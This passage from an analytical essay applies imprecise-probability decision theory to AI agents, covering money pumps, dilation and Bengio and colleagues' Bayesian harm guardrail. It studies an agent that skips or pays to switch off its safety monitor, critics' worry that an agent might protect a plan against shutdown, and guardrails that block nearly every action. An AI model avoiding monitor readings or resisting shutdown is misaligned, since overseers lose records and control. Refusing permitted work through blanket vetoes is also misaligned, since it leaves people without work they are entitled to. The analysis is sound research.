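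On her account, an agent with an imprecise belief acts on a precise one that it *identifies with* for the time being. People rarely change the belief they identify with in the few seconds between Elga's bets, so they rarely refuse both. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) explains identifying as *accepting* a probability, which means taking it as a premise for some purpose without necessarily believing it. For example, a builder planning a project might accept the top of each subcontractor's price range.

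The database agent could similarly report the range from 0.05 to 0.40 but use 0.20 as its working value for one maintenance job. While it keeps that value, it chooses like a precise agent and avoids all three charges. But Moss's account relies on a fact about human psychology, whereas software can change its working value instantly. The designer would have to specify how long the value lasts, and would still have no evidence for choosing 0.20 over 0.15.

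### Looking forward but not back

Sud keeps Elga's requirements and still finds a permissive rule, Forward Looking, that handles the two bets. Under this rule, the agent considers the sequences of choices still ahead of it. A sequence is *admissible* if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the credal set. If some action guarantees an admissible sequence whatever the agent later does, the agent must avoid any action that lacks this guarantee.

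If the agent accepts A, it will end with either A alone or both bets, and both results are admissible. If it refuses A, it may then refuse B too, and ending with neither bet is not admissible. So it must accept A, and can then accept or refuse B. The rule doesn't depend on past choices, so it satisfies Separability. Sud proves that the rule works for any finite series of choices between two bets on a single proposition.

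It stops working when there are more options. In Sud's game show, a contestant picks one of doors 1, 2 and 3, then one of doors 4, 5 and 6, and wins the sum of the two prizes. The prizes depend on whether a proposition $q$ is true, and the probability of $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Door | Dollars if q is true | Dollars if q is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
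| 4 | 4 | −4 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

Doors 4, 5 and 6 are each best at some probability, so the contestant may pick any of them in the second round. Every opening choice can then lead to a pair that pays less than some other pair whether or not $q$ is true. Doors 1 and 5 pay 5 or 9 dollars and doors 3 and 5 pay 4 or 11, while doors 2 and 6 pay 7 or 12. Doors 2 and 4 pay 9 or 6, while doors 1 and 6 pay 11 or 7. Looking forward is therefore not enough to ensure that the contestant avoids a poor pair.

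Sud's rule also covers only an agent's own later choices. If one agent decides whether to take bet A, and a twin with the same beliefs and goal decides whether to take bet B, the rule allows both to refuse. A company that runs many copies of the same agent is in that position.

### A test that these rules fail

*A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2018) turns Ellsberg's urn of 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones into a sequence of two choices. The agent first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue, and then between a bet on "not blue" and a bet on "not red". The agent makes both choices before any marble is drawn. A separate draw then settles each bet, and the first marble goes back in the urn before the second draw.

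An agent that prefers known odds picks red and then "not red", and wins 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 bet on average. Let $b$ be the probability of blue. Picking red and then "not blue" wins 4/3 − $b$ bets on average, and picking blue and then "not red" wins 2/3 + $b$. One of these is more than 1 unless $b$ is 1/3. The rules of Moss, Susanna Rinard and Sud all handle Elga's bets by checking whether a single distribution supports the whole sequence, so they cannot support a strict preference for the known odds. At $b$ = 1/3 the agent is indifferent, and a tiny bonus on blue would change its choice.

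Γ-maximin does better. Bradley says that it requires Ellsberg's choices, which is true if the agent judges each choice alone. If the agent counts both bets together, as it must to take Elga's sure gain, then picking blue and "not blue" is worth exactly 1, the same as Ellsberg's choices, because $b$ is the same for both draws. The rule then permits Ellsberg's choices but doesn't require them, which is enough to pass Bradley's test.

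Defenders of the failing rules could reply that Elga's bets depend on one event and Bradley's on two separate draws, so the cases need not get the same treatment. They could also give up Ellsberg's choices, but these are a common reason for using credal sets. No agent with precise probabilities can have those preferences either, so the test does not support Elga. Bradley is still unhappy with Γ-maximin because it ranks every pair of actions, so the agent cannot suspend judgement.

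### A money pump for the database agent

Suppose the database agent has decided on the staged run, worth 6 − 8$p$. It is then offered the option of handing the change to a human, worth 3. Maximality permits the switch because handing over is better when $p$ is above 0.375. Next, the agent is offered a return to the staged run, now worth 0.5 less. Maximality permits this too, because 5.5 − 8$p$ is more than 3 when $p$ is below about 0.31. If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with its original plan but is worse off by 0.5, whatever $p$ is.

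E-admissibility permits the same two swaps, because it agrees with maximality when there are only two options. This can happen without a hostile trader, since the 0.5 could be an engineer's time wasted when an agent reconsiders a decision it has already made.

Maximality does not limit the agent's total loss. Earlier losses lower the value of both options equally, so each comparison has the same result as the first time. Maximality therefore permits the same two swaps again, and the agent loses another 0.5 each time it makes both.

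Under Γ-maximin, the pump stops halfway. The agent swaps the staged run, which has a lower expectation of 2.8, for handing over, which has a lower expectation of 3, and then refuses to swap back. Γ-maximax and the Hurwicz rule also protect the agent from swaps like these, because each gives every option a fixed score and the agent swaps only if the score does not fall.

Minimax regret has no such protection, because an option's score depends on what it is up against. Suppose the credal set contains three distributions and their mixtures, and three actions have these expected values:

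| Action | First distribution | Second distribution | Third distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An agent that uses minimax regret to compare two actions at a time prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In each pair, the preferred action falls short of the other by at most 1, while the other can fall short by 2. An agent that holds X will therefore pay 0.1 to get Z, another 0.1 to get Y and another 0.1 to get back to X, for a certain loss of 0.3. Minimax regret requires each of these trades unless the agent looks ahead, whereas maximality only permits the trades in its money pump.

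Bewley's status quo rule also prevents trading down, because it allows a swap only when the new option is better at every $p$. But an agent that applies the rule to Elga's bets one at a time refuses both, because neither is better than not betting at every $p$, and so it misses the sure gain from taking both.

### Petersen's rule for incomplete preferences

An agent can avoid both faults by choosing among whole plans. Sami Petersen proposed such a rule in 2023, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It applies to any agent with *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options, the agent neither prefers one nor counts them as equally good. Maximality gives the database agent such preferences.

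At the start, the agent discards every plan that leads to a worse result than another available plan. It may follow any remaining plan, and at each later step it takes only actions that belong to one of those plans. If the database agent foresees the two swaps, it has three plans: keep the staged run, switch to handing the change over and stay there, or switch and then switch back. The last is worse than the first at every $p$, so the agent discards it. The agent may still hand the change over, but it must then refuse to switch back. In Elga's case, it discards the plan of refusing both bets.

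Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with something worse, by its own preferences, than another plan would have given it. The proof covers decision trees of any size, as long as the tree describes the problem as the agent understands it. He also asks whether repeated choices gradually force the agent to rank options it could not rank before, an effect he calls *trammelling*. This does not happen if the agent knows all its options at the start. If unforeseen options appear, some old ones can drop out, but the rule never forces a complete ranking.

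The rule violates Separability. After handing over, the agent must refuse a staged run that costs 0.5 more, though it could accept the same offer if it had never been offered the cheaper version. Elga would ask why a lost opportunity should matter to an agent that cares only about payoffs. A designer can reasonably answer that they are choosing a policy for the whole sequence, and that a policy that allows the agent to go back is worse. It is harder to say whether the agent itself has a reason to keep to its plan, a question philosophers discuss under the name of resolute choice.

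Critics object that the agent still behaves as if its preferences were complete. Suppose it can make the staged run now, or hand over and keep the option of later switching back to a staged run worth 0.1 more. It has no preference between the staged run and handing over. But making the staged run now is worse than handing over and later switching to the better one, so the rule requires it to hand over.

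This matters for a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants AI agents to have no preference about when humans shut them down. Such an agent is supposed to have no reason to interfere with its off switch. Critics fear that if a later gain depended on whether the switch was used, the agent would adopt a plan to get that gain and protect the plan.

Petersen replies that no complete ranking predicts the agent's choices across different problems. After handing over, the agent may either stay with that choice or take the better staged run. A complete ranking can allow both choices only if it ranks them as equally good. If so, the agent would always choose a version of handing over worth 0.1 more when that was added to the options. But it may still choose the staged run, which is worth more when $p$ is low.

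The reply refutes the claim that the preferences have become complete. But each plan the agent carries out may still look exactly like one chosen by an agent with complete preferences, which is what worries the critics. Petersen agrees that his rule alone does not make an agent safe to shut down, and Thornley's proposal adds further conditions. The result is more useful for the database agent, because the company mainly needs to know that its agent will not accept a series of offers that returns it to where it started, but worse off. The agent must keep a record of the options it has passed up so that it can tell which of its remaining choices would complete a discarded plan.

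## Will the agent keep to its plan as evidence arrives?

Choosing among whole plans protected the database agent from a series of bad swaps, but that agent's beliefs never changed. In practice, an agent learns between steps, for example when a test passes or a warning light comes on, and its credal set changes. An action from the plan that was best at the start may then fail the rule that selected the plan, even though the agent knew from the beginning what it might learn.

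### Updating one distribution at a time

When a precise agent learns that an event $E$ has happened, it replaces each probability with the probability given $E$. The standard rule for a credal set does this to every distribution in it, leaving out any that gave $E$ no chance:

$$\mathcal{M} \mid E = \{\, p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in \mathcal{M},\; p(E) > 0 \,\}.$$

Suppose an agent puts the probability that a database change is faulty between 0.05 and 0.40, and a test flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. If the test doesn't flag the change, the range narrows to about 0.01 to 0.13. If the test does flag it, the range widens to about 0.30 to 0.84, but the agent has still learned something useful because both ends of the range are much higher.

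In some problems the range of probabilities widens whatever the agent observes. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) repeats an example from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second toss lands heads is one half. Once the agent has seen the first toss, whether heads or tails, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

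### A warning light of unknown quality

Suppose an AI agent is considering an action that causes harm with probability exactly 0.5. Acting has utility 10 if the action is safe and −6 if it is harmful, and deferring to a human has utility 0. Before deciding, the agent can check a monitor that shows either a warning or an all-clear. The monitor is right with probability $q$, whether or not the action is harmful, and the agent knows only that $q$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The monitor may therefore be mostly right, no better than chance, or mostly wrong.

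A warning appears with probability 0.5$q$ + 0.5(1 − $q$) = 0.5, so

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.5q}{0.5} = q, \qquad P(\text{harm} \mid \text{all-clear}) = 1 - q.$$

Before the reading, the agent knew that the probability of harm was exactly 0.5. After either reading, it knows only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. This happens because the monitor is equally likely to be right whether or not there is harm. If the light itself were independent of harm, it would carry no information and the probability would stay at 0.5.

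The agent has four plans for responding to the light:

| Plan | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act after either reading | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Act only after an all-clear | 8q − 3 | −2.2 | 4.2 |
| Act only after a warning | 5 − 8q | −2.2 | 4.2 |
| Defer after either reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Γ-maximin selects the plan of acting after either reading, which is worth 2 for every $q$. Whichever reading the light then shows, acting has an expected value between −4.4 and 8.4, while deferring is worth 0. Γ-maximin therefore requires the agent to defer, abandoning its plan although nothing unforeseen has happened.

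Maximality permits the first three plans and rules out deferring whatever the reading, because acting whatever the reading is better for every $q$. Once a reading arrives, maximality permits both acting and deferring. The agent can therefore keep to its plan. But if it applies the rule afresh at each step, it may also defer after a warning and after an all-clear, which is the plan it had excluded.

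An agent using the Hurwicz rule keeps to its plan only if its pessimism index lies between about 0.34 and 0.66. With a higher index, it plans to act and then defers, like a Γ-maximin agent. With a lower index, it plans to act after only one of the readings, because it gives more weight to the best case, in which the monitor is very good or very bad, but it then acts after both.

### Is it a mistake for the belief to widen?

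The philosopher Roger White thinks that dilation counts against credal sets. He argues, in part, that a signal of unknown reliability should not affect the agent's belief at all. But the reading is irrelevant to harm only if $q$ is exactly 0.5, and the agent doesn't know that it is. At any other value the reading is evidence, but the agent cannot tell whether it makes harm more or less likely.

White's other objection relies on reflection, the principle that an agent's present beliefs must match the beliefs it expects to have later. He argues that if the agent knows its probability of harm will be 0.1 to 0.9 after either reading, that should be its probability already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two later beliefs share an interval but are different sets. A distribution with $q$ = 0.9 gives harm a probability of 0.9 after a warning and 0.1 after an all-clear,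 and a distribution with $q$ = 0.1 does the reverse. No distribution makes harm likely after both readings, and each one averages to 0.5 across them, so each satisfies reflection separately.

The reply justifies the credal set, but not a report that contains only the interval. Suppose the agent reports "0.1 to 0.9" every time it looks at the monitor. Over many such cases, harm will occur half the time, so the report is much wider than it needs to be. To test whether an updating rule is *calibrated*, Grünwald and Halpern group all the observations that lead to the same report about harm, then check whether the report matches what the agent should believe given only that one of those observations occurred. Here both readings lead to the same report, so it should be exactly 0.5. They prove that if a credal set includes its mixtures, the observations can always be grouped so that the reports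 are calibrated and as narrow as possible. For this monitor, both readings belong in one group, so the agent ignores the light and reports 0.5.

### Four ways to respond

A designer can deal with the inconsistency in four ways. For a Γ-maximin agent with this monitor, they lead to the following behaviour:

| Approach | What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only the present step | looks, then defers | 0 |
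| Foresee later choices | refuses to look, then acts | 2, less anything it pays |
| Keep to the plan | looks, then acts | 2 |
| Enlarge the credal set | defers from the outset | 0 |

An agent that considers only the present step looks at the monitor because looking has no penalty and the agent plans to act anyway. After looking, it defers instead, giving up 2 units that it could have had for every value of $q$.

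Decision theorists use the term *sophisticated choice* for an agent that foresees its later choices and treats them as facts it cannot change. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, compare such an agent to Odysseus, who would most like to sail past the sirens untied and stay on board, but has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he would jump. The Γ-maximin agent knows that it will defer after any reading, so looking is worth 0 to it. Not looking is worth 2, so it would give up as much as 2 units to avoid seeing the monitor.

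The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of keeping to the plan, or *resolute choice*. The resolute agent looks at the light and acts regardless of what it shows. The drawback is that it must sometimes do what its own rule would forbid if it had no plan. A second agent would defer if it had the same beliefs and had just seen the same warning but had never made a plan.

The plan is worth 2 because gains after one reading make up for losses after the other. If $q$ is 0.9, acting loses 4.4 on average after a warning and gains 8.4 after an all-clear. An argument against keeping to the plan after a warning is that the all-clear can no longer happen, so an agent that cares only about what is still possible has no reason to count the gains it would have brought. An argument for keeping to the plan is that agents that do so do better on average than agents that abandon it, whatever $q$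 is. A company that runs the agent on many actions receives that average.

Jean-Yves Jaffray's *Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities* (1999) tries to respect both points by separating what the agent prefers from what it does. The agent's preferences at each step depend only on what can still happen, so after a warning it prefers to defer. But it acts on an agreement among its earlier and later selves to carry out a plan that no other plan beats. This describes a person's self-control fairly well, but software may not need such an agreement, because a designer can store the plan and have the agent execute it.

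### Does the opponent move before or after the light?

Grünwald and Halpern think the appearance of inconsistency comes from confusing two games. In both, a bookie who wants the agent to do badly picks a distribution from the credal set. The games differ in when the bookie picks.

If the bookie must fix $q$ before the light comes on, acting regardless of the reading earns 2 on average whatever $q$ he picks, and no other plan guarantees as much. If he picks $q$ after seeing the light, the reading still informs the agent but helps the bookie more. He chooses $q$ = 0.9 after a warning and $q$ = 0.1 after an all-clear. Harm then has a probability of 0.9 in both cases, so the agent should defer.

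Grünwald and Halpern prove that this holds in general. The plan with the best worst case at the start is an equilibrium strategy in the first game, and the choice with the best worst case after updating is an equilibrium strategy in the second. An agent that knows which game it is in has the same best strategy before and after the observation.

A designer can check which game fits the agent's situation. If $q$ is a fixed property of the monitor, it can't change after the light comes on, and an agent that defers after both readings is guarding against an impossible combination. If an attacker can see the reading and then tamper with the action, the second game fits better and deferring makes sense. The games show which worst case the agent is preparing for, but they don't prove that worst-case planning is right, because most agents face no bookie, as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge.

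The same analysis explains why the agent plans to ignore the light. Ignoring an observation gives the best worst case if, for every probability of harm the credal set allows, it contains a distribution with that probability under which the observation is irrelevant to harm. For the monitor, $q$ = 0.5 gives such a distribution. Sometimes the best plan neither ignores the observation nor follows from updating on it. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with a goat behind it, and the contestant may switch. The contestant does not know how the host chooses when he could open either of two doors. If switching has a tiny penalty, the best worst-case plan is always to switch. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened never switches, and one who updates first and then applies the worst-case rule switches only about half the time.

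Updating can also make an agent give up a nearly certain gain. In an example adapted from Grünwald and Halpern, the agent has two theories about a trial run of its action. The trial has a 99% chance of passing under one theory and a 99% chance of failing under the other. Under each theory, the action is safe with probability 0.99 after the more likely result and 0.01 after the less likely one. The action is therefore about 98% likely to be safe under either theory, and acting is worth about 9.7. But if the trial passes, the updated set includes both 0.99 and 0.01 as probabilities that the action is safe, so a Γ-maximin agent defers.

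The second theory gave a pass only a 1% chance, yet it influences the decision as much after the pass as before. Updating each distribution separately never reduces a theory's influence for predicting badly, unless the theory gave the evidence zero probability. Other updating rules, such as the α-cut rule, drop distributions that gave the evidence too low a probability.

### Enlarging the set until plan and action agree

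The remaining way out changes the agent's beliefs. A *rectangular set* contains every combination of the agent's one-step beliefs. To make a credal set rectangular, the agent takes any probability the set allows for the observation and combines it with any updated distribution the set allows after each possible result. With $X$ as the observation, Grünwald and Halpern write the enlarged set as

$$\langle \mathcal{M} \rangle = \{\, p : p_X \in \mathcal{M}_X \text{ and } p(\cdot \mid x) \in \mathcal{M} \mid x \text{ whenever } p(x) > 0 \,\},$$

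where $p_X$ is the probability distribution that $p$ gives to the observation alone.

The monitor still gives a warning with probability 0.5, but the probabilities of harm after a warning, $h_1$, and after an all-clear, $h_2$, can now each take any value from 0.1 to 0.9 independently of the other. The overall probability of harm, $0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2$, therefore also ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Over this set, acting whatever the reading has a lower expectation of −4.4, and acting after only one of the two readings has a lower expectation of −2.2. The Γ-maximin agent therefore defers from the outset and has no reason to change its mind later or to avoid the monitor.

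The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that if a worst-case agent with a rectangular set will prefer one plan to another whatever it observes, it also prefers that plan beforehand. Their result assumes that every observation has a positive probability under every distribution. They also proved a converse, that an agent whose preferences are consistent in this way and satisfy their other axioms can be represented as using Γ-maximin with a rectangular set. Grünwald and Halpern prove the related result that, for a single observation, any choice with the best worst case after the observation also belongs to a plan with the best worst case before it.

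Robust Markov decision processes use the same idea over many steps. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states, with probabilities that depend on its current state and action. In the robust version those probabilities are known only to lie in a set. The usual assumption is that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, which lets the agent calculate its best guaranteed value by working backwards from the last step:

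$$V_t(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff and $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the value of the next state. Without the rectangular assumption, this shortcut can give the wrong answer, because a distribution that is worst at one step may not be worst at another.

A rectangular set discards the information in the links between steps, including the monitor agent's knowledge that the probability of harm was exactly 0.5. If the agent faces a hundred such actions, it gives up an expected gain of 200 units to guard against a monitor that is right when it warns and wrong when it reassures. That precaution is sensible if conditions can change between steps, but otherwise the designer has made the agent consistent by giving it beliefs that its evidence contradicts.

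### Working backwards over plans

A long task has too many plans to list. A precise agent avoids listing them by solving the last decisions first and replacing each with its expected value. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) adapt this method to credal sets in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*. Since a decision no longer has a single expected value, their method keeps every partial plan that the choice rule permits at each point, combines these plans at the preceding point, and applies the rule again.

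Under maximality, the monitor agent first considers its choice after each reading, and it keeps both acting and deferring as options whether the reading is a warning or an all-clear. These options combine into four plans. Applying maximality again removes the plan that defers whatever the reading, which leaves the same three plans the agent would have found by comparing all four at the start.

Huntley and Troffaes prove that this agreement holds for maximality and E-admissibility whenever no event in the problem has a lower probability of zero. It can fail for interval dominance and Γ-maximin. Under Γ-maximin, the monitor agent keeps only the option to defer after each reading, so the method discards the best plan before comparing whole plans. The one plan left is to defer after both readings, which is worse than acting after both for every value of $q$.

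Interval dominance fails because adding the same uncertain payoff to two options can make their intervals overlap. In Huntley and Troffaes's example, an agent has an even chance of reaching either of two branches. In the first, it can choose a certain payoff of 1 or a gamble worth between 2 and 3, so it drops the certain payoff if it gets there. In the second, it faces a gamble worth between 1 and 3. At the start, the plan to take the certain payoff is worth 1 to 2, and the plan to gamble is worth 1.5 to 3. These intervals overlap, so interval dominance eliminates neither plan. It can still serve as a first filter at each decision point, as it can for a single decision.

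The case that Huntley and Troffaes cite against Γ-maximin comes from Seidenfeld's 2004 comparison of it with E-admissibility. In the monitor example, E-admissibility differs from Γ-maximin by requiring one distribution to support the whole plan. Deferring is best after a warning only if $q$ is at least 0.625, and best after an all-clear only if $q$ is at most 0.375. No value of $q$ supports both, so the plan to defer after either reading is never E-admissible. But the problem returns with Isaac Levi's second step, which uses security to choose between E-admissible actions. After either reading, both actions are E-admissible and deferring is more secure, so an agent that follows this step defers every time.

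The method can greatly reduce computation. Huntley and Troffaes give the example of an oil company that can drill immediately, give up, or pay for a test with three possible results before deciding. The company has ten possible plans, but the method never compares more than three at a time, and it selects drilling without testing. If the credal set is very wide, the method eliminates few partial plans at each stage, and the list may still grow too long to store.

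The agent has to select one permitted plan and record it before the light comes on. Deferring after a warning is part of the plan to trust the light, and deferring after an all-clear is part of the plan to do the opposite of what the light indicates. An agent that only checks whether each action belongs to some permitted plan could therefore defer in both cases, which follows neither plan.

### Is refusing free information always irrational?

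The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a precise agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. For each possible observation $x$, it can choose the action that is then best, so

$$\sum_x p(x) \max_a E_p(a \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_x p(x)\, E_p(a \mid x) = \max_a E_p(a).$$

The left side is the value of choosing after looking, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. "Free" means that looking doesn't change the payoffs. In Bradley and Steele's example, learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel is not free.

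Good's theorem applies to every distribution in the monitor agent's set. At $q$ = 0.9, following the light is worth 4.2, compared with 2 for acting without looking. At $q$ = 0.5, looking makes no difference. So under each distribution, looking at the monitor is at least as good as not looking, if that distribution alone determines the later decision. But the agent decides using the whole set, and it is expected to defer after an all-clear. At $q$ = 0.9, acting would be better than deferring at that point, and if the agent is going to defer, it does better not to look.

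Bradley and Steele present three claims that cannot all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise beliefs can be rational, and every plausible rule for imprecise beliefs allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. They weaken the first claim to say that a rule may permit an agent to refuse free evidence but must never require it. Γ-maximin sometimes requires refusal, but maximality never does, even when the agent cannot predict which permitted action it will take later. Their proof builds on Good's. For each distribution, one of the ways the agent might respond after looking at the evidence is the best response under that distribution, and responding that way is worth at least as much as not looking. Refusing is therefore never certain to be better than looking. They note that the result also holds for E-admissibility.

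An argument by Seidenfeld explains why Γ-maximin and maximality differ. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers "B if Z happens, otherwise C" to "A if Z happens, otherwise C". This violates independence, the axiom that Γ-maximin gives up. If the agent learns whether Z happens before choosing, it will choose A if Z happens, which leaves it with the lottery it likes less. If it chooses without learning, it can take the lottery with B, which it prefers, so it will pay a little to stay ignorant. Maximality keeps independence and instead gives up the complete ranking of actions.

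Permitting the agent to refuse evidence, rather than requiring it to, is still a weak safeguard. Under Bradley and Steele's version of maximality, the monitor agent may give up as much as 4.2 units to avoid looking, which is more than the Γ-maximin agent would give up. At $q$ = 0.9, the monitor agent cannot rule out that, after looking, it will act on a warning and defer on an all-clear. That would be worth −2.2, the same as giving up 4.2 units and acting without looking.

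Bradley and Steele doubt that any plausible rule does better, but this depends on their view that an agent must take its later choices as given. A resolute agent never has to pay to avoid information, because it could look, ignore what it saw, act as it would have without looking, and keep the payment. If the agent compares whole plans, both Γ-maximin and maximality therefore rule out paying any amount to avoid the light. Refusing free information can be reasonable for an agent that cannot trust itself to keep to a plan, but the fault is in the later choice, and a designer who can correct that choice should do so.

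Looking at whole plans leaves open how much the agent should pay to see the light. Under maximality, it may pay up to 2.2 because following the light could be worth as much as 4.2, even though the monitor may be useless. Huntley and Troffaes find a similar range for a walker who can buy a newspaper with a weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. With precise probabilities, she should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 1.2 units. With a credal set and maximality, she must buy it if it costs less than 0.58, must not buy it if it costs more than 1.58, and may do either in between.

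### When an agent avoids a safety reading

A Γ-maximin agent that can choose whether to consult its monitor will skip the check, and might give up something of value to have the monitor switched off. It avoids the reading because it expects to be too cautious afterwards, not because it has a bad goal or something to hide. An engineer who sees only the skipped checks cannot easily distinguish this agent from one that wants to avoid oversight, and in both cases the company loses the record that the checks would have produced.

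The payoffs in the example also leave out the reading's value to anyone other than the agent. An engineer may want the readings from a hundred actions to find out how good the monitor is, even if a single reading is no use to the agent. The designer can add that benefit to the payoffs or make the reading compulsory. A compulsory reading stops the agent from avoiding the monitor, but the agent will defer every time unless it also keeps to its plan.

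Testing the monitor is a better remedy than either, because the conflict disappears once the agent knows that $q$ is above 0.625. Knowing only that the monitor is no worse than chance is not enough. If $q$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the Γ-maximin agent will act after an all-clear and defer after a warning. That plan could be worth as little as 1, so the agent would still give up as much as 1 unit to avoid looking. Suppose instead that engineers try the monitor on 100 known cases and it is right in 80, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval for $q$ of about 0.71 to 0.87. If the agent uses that range, following the light is worth at least 2.7. Γ-maximin and maximality both select that plan at the start, and both still require it after either reading.

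## How do agents that guard against the worst plausible case perform as they learn?

Evidence can often make a worst-case rule workable, as testing the monitor did, but a cautious agent may never collect that evidence, because an agent that refuses to act learns nothing about what the action would have done.

### A veto based on the most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *guardrail*, which checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The agent has a list of theories about how the world works, and each theory gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive.

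Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members vote, the one who correctly predicts harm may lose. The highest probability of harm that any member gives is a safe upper bound on the true one. But a long list will include some absurd theories, so the guardrail first drops those with too little weight. It sorts the theories from most to least probable and keeps the $n$-th theory if

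$$P(i_n \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid D),$$

where $D$ is the data so far. The cutoff $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the pessimism index in the Hurwicz rule. The guardrail vetoes the action if any theory it has kept puts the probability of harm above a threshold set by the designer.

Suppose the database agent has four theories about a proposed change:

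| Theory | Weight after the data | Probability of harm | Kept at α = 0.05 | Kept at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 | no | yes |

The weighted average probability of harm is about 0.038, so an agent that compares this average with a threshold of 0.05 makes the change. The guardrail vetoes it at either cutoff, because its bound on the risk is 0.2 with the higher cutoff and 0.9 with the lower. Unlike Γ-maximin, the guardrail ignores the change's potential benefits.

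### What the guarantee requires

Let $\pi$ be the prior weight of the true theory, whichever that is. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha < \delta\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \text{ kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid i)$$

for every action the agent considers, at every point in time.

The proof tracks the weight of the true theory, which tends to rise because that theory generated the data, though an unlucky run of data can lower it. The reciprocal of this weight never rises in expectation, so by Ville's inequality it has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight never falls below $\delta$ times its own starting value, $\pi$. If the cutoff is lower than $\delta\pi$, the guardrail then always keeps the true theory, and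 its bound is never below the true probability of harm.

If the four theories start with equal weights of 0.25, a cutoff of 0.01 gives a guarantee that holds with a probability of almost 96%, and a cutoff of 0.05 lowers this to almost 80%. If the true theory starts with a weight of only 0.01, a cutoff of 0.01 gives no guarantee. The designer cannot check whether the cutoff is low enough, because nobody knows which theory is true. If the true theory is missing from the list, its prior weight is zero and no cutoff gives a guarantee.

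The guarantee does not require independent data, which is useful because an agent's actions affect what it observes. For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler version that uses the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. In the example, that is theory D, with a product of 0.018 against 0.016 for theory C, so the bound is again 0.9. This version holds only after enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much.

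Both versions limit the risk of each action but not the total risk. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 5% chance of harm, stays within a threshold of 0.05 every time but is more than 99% likely to cause harm at least once.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. Each of the ten arms had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. An arm's reward was the number of features it had from a hidden list, plus random noise. If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was close to the average reward of the best arm, so an agent that sought high rewards was likely to cause an explosion. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

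The comparison included the two worst-case guardrails described above, one that used the average probability of harm, and one that used the true theory, which an agent would not normally know.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | near zero at low thresholds, frequent at 0.1 | generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | none at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | generally lower than with the true theory |
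| Worst case, α near 1 | frequent, because it rarely refused an arm | higher up to a point, then limited by early explosions |
| Worst case, α near 0 | few | low, because it refused almost every arm |
| Worst case for independent data | about as few as with α near 0 | about as low as with α near 0 |

Even the guardrail with the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, an agent has about a 93% chance of at least one explosion within 25 steps.

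With moderate cutoffs, the worst-case guardrail performed much like the one based on the average. It sometimes had more explosions and a lower reward, and sometimes fewer explosions and a higher reward. The experiment therefore gives no general reason to prefer the worst-case guardrail.

The theorem also guarantees nothing unless the cutoff $\alpha$ is very low. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start, so the true one had a prior weight of about 0.001. $\alpha$ must be below that weight for any guarantee, and below 0.00005 for 95% confidence. With cutoffs near zero, the guardrail refused almost everything, even with a more lenient threshold.

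At higher cutoffs, the bound still exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms whose true probability of harm was 0.5, a high cutoff usually gave an estimate that was too low. Most of the cases where the bound was high enough came from less dangerous arms.

### Paralysis by veto

A guardrail can paralyze an agent by blocking nearly every action. In the experiment, the episode ended if the guardrail blocked every arm, so stopping was always safe, but an AI agent may have no safe way to stop. If the database has a security hole and the probability of an attack could be as high as 0.50, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 also blocks leaving the database alone. The designer has to specify what happens when the guardrail blocks every action, and calling a human works only if the human can respond in time.

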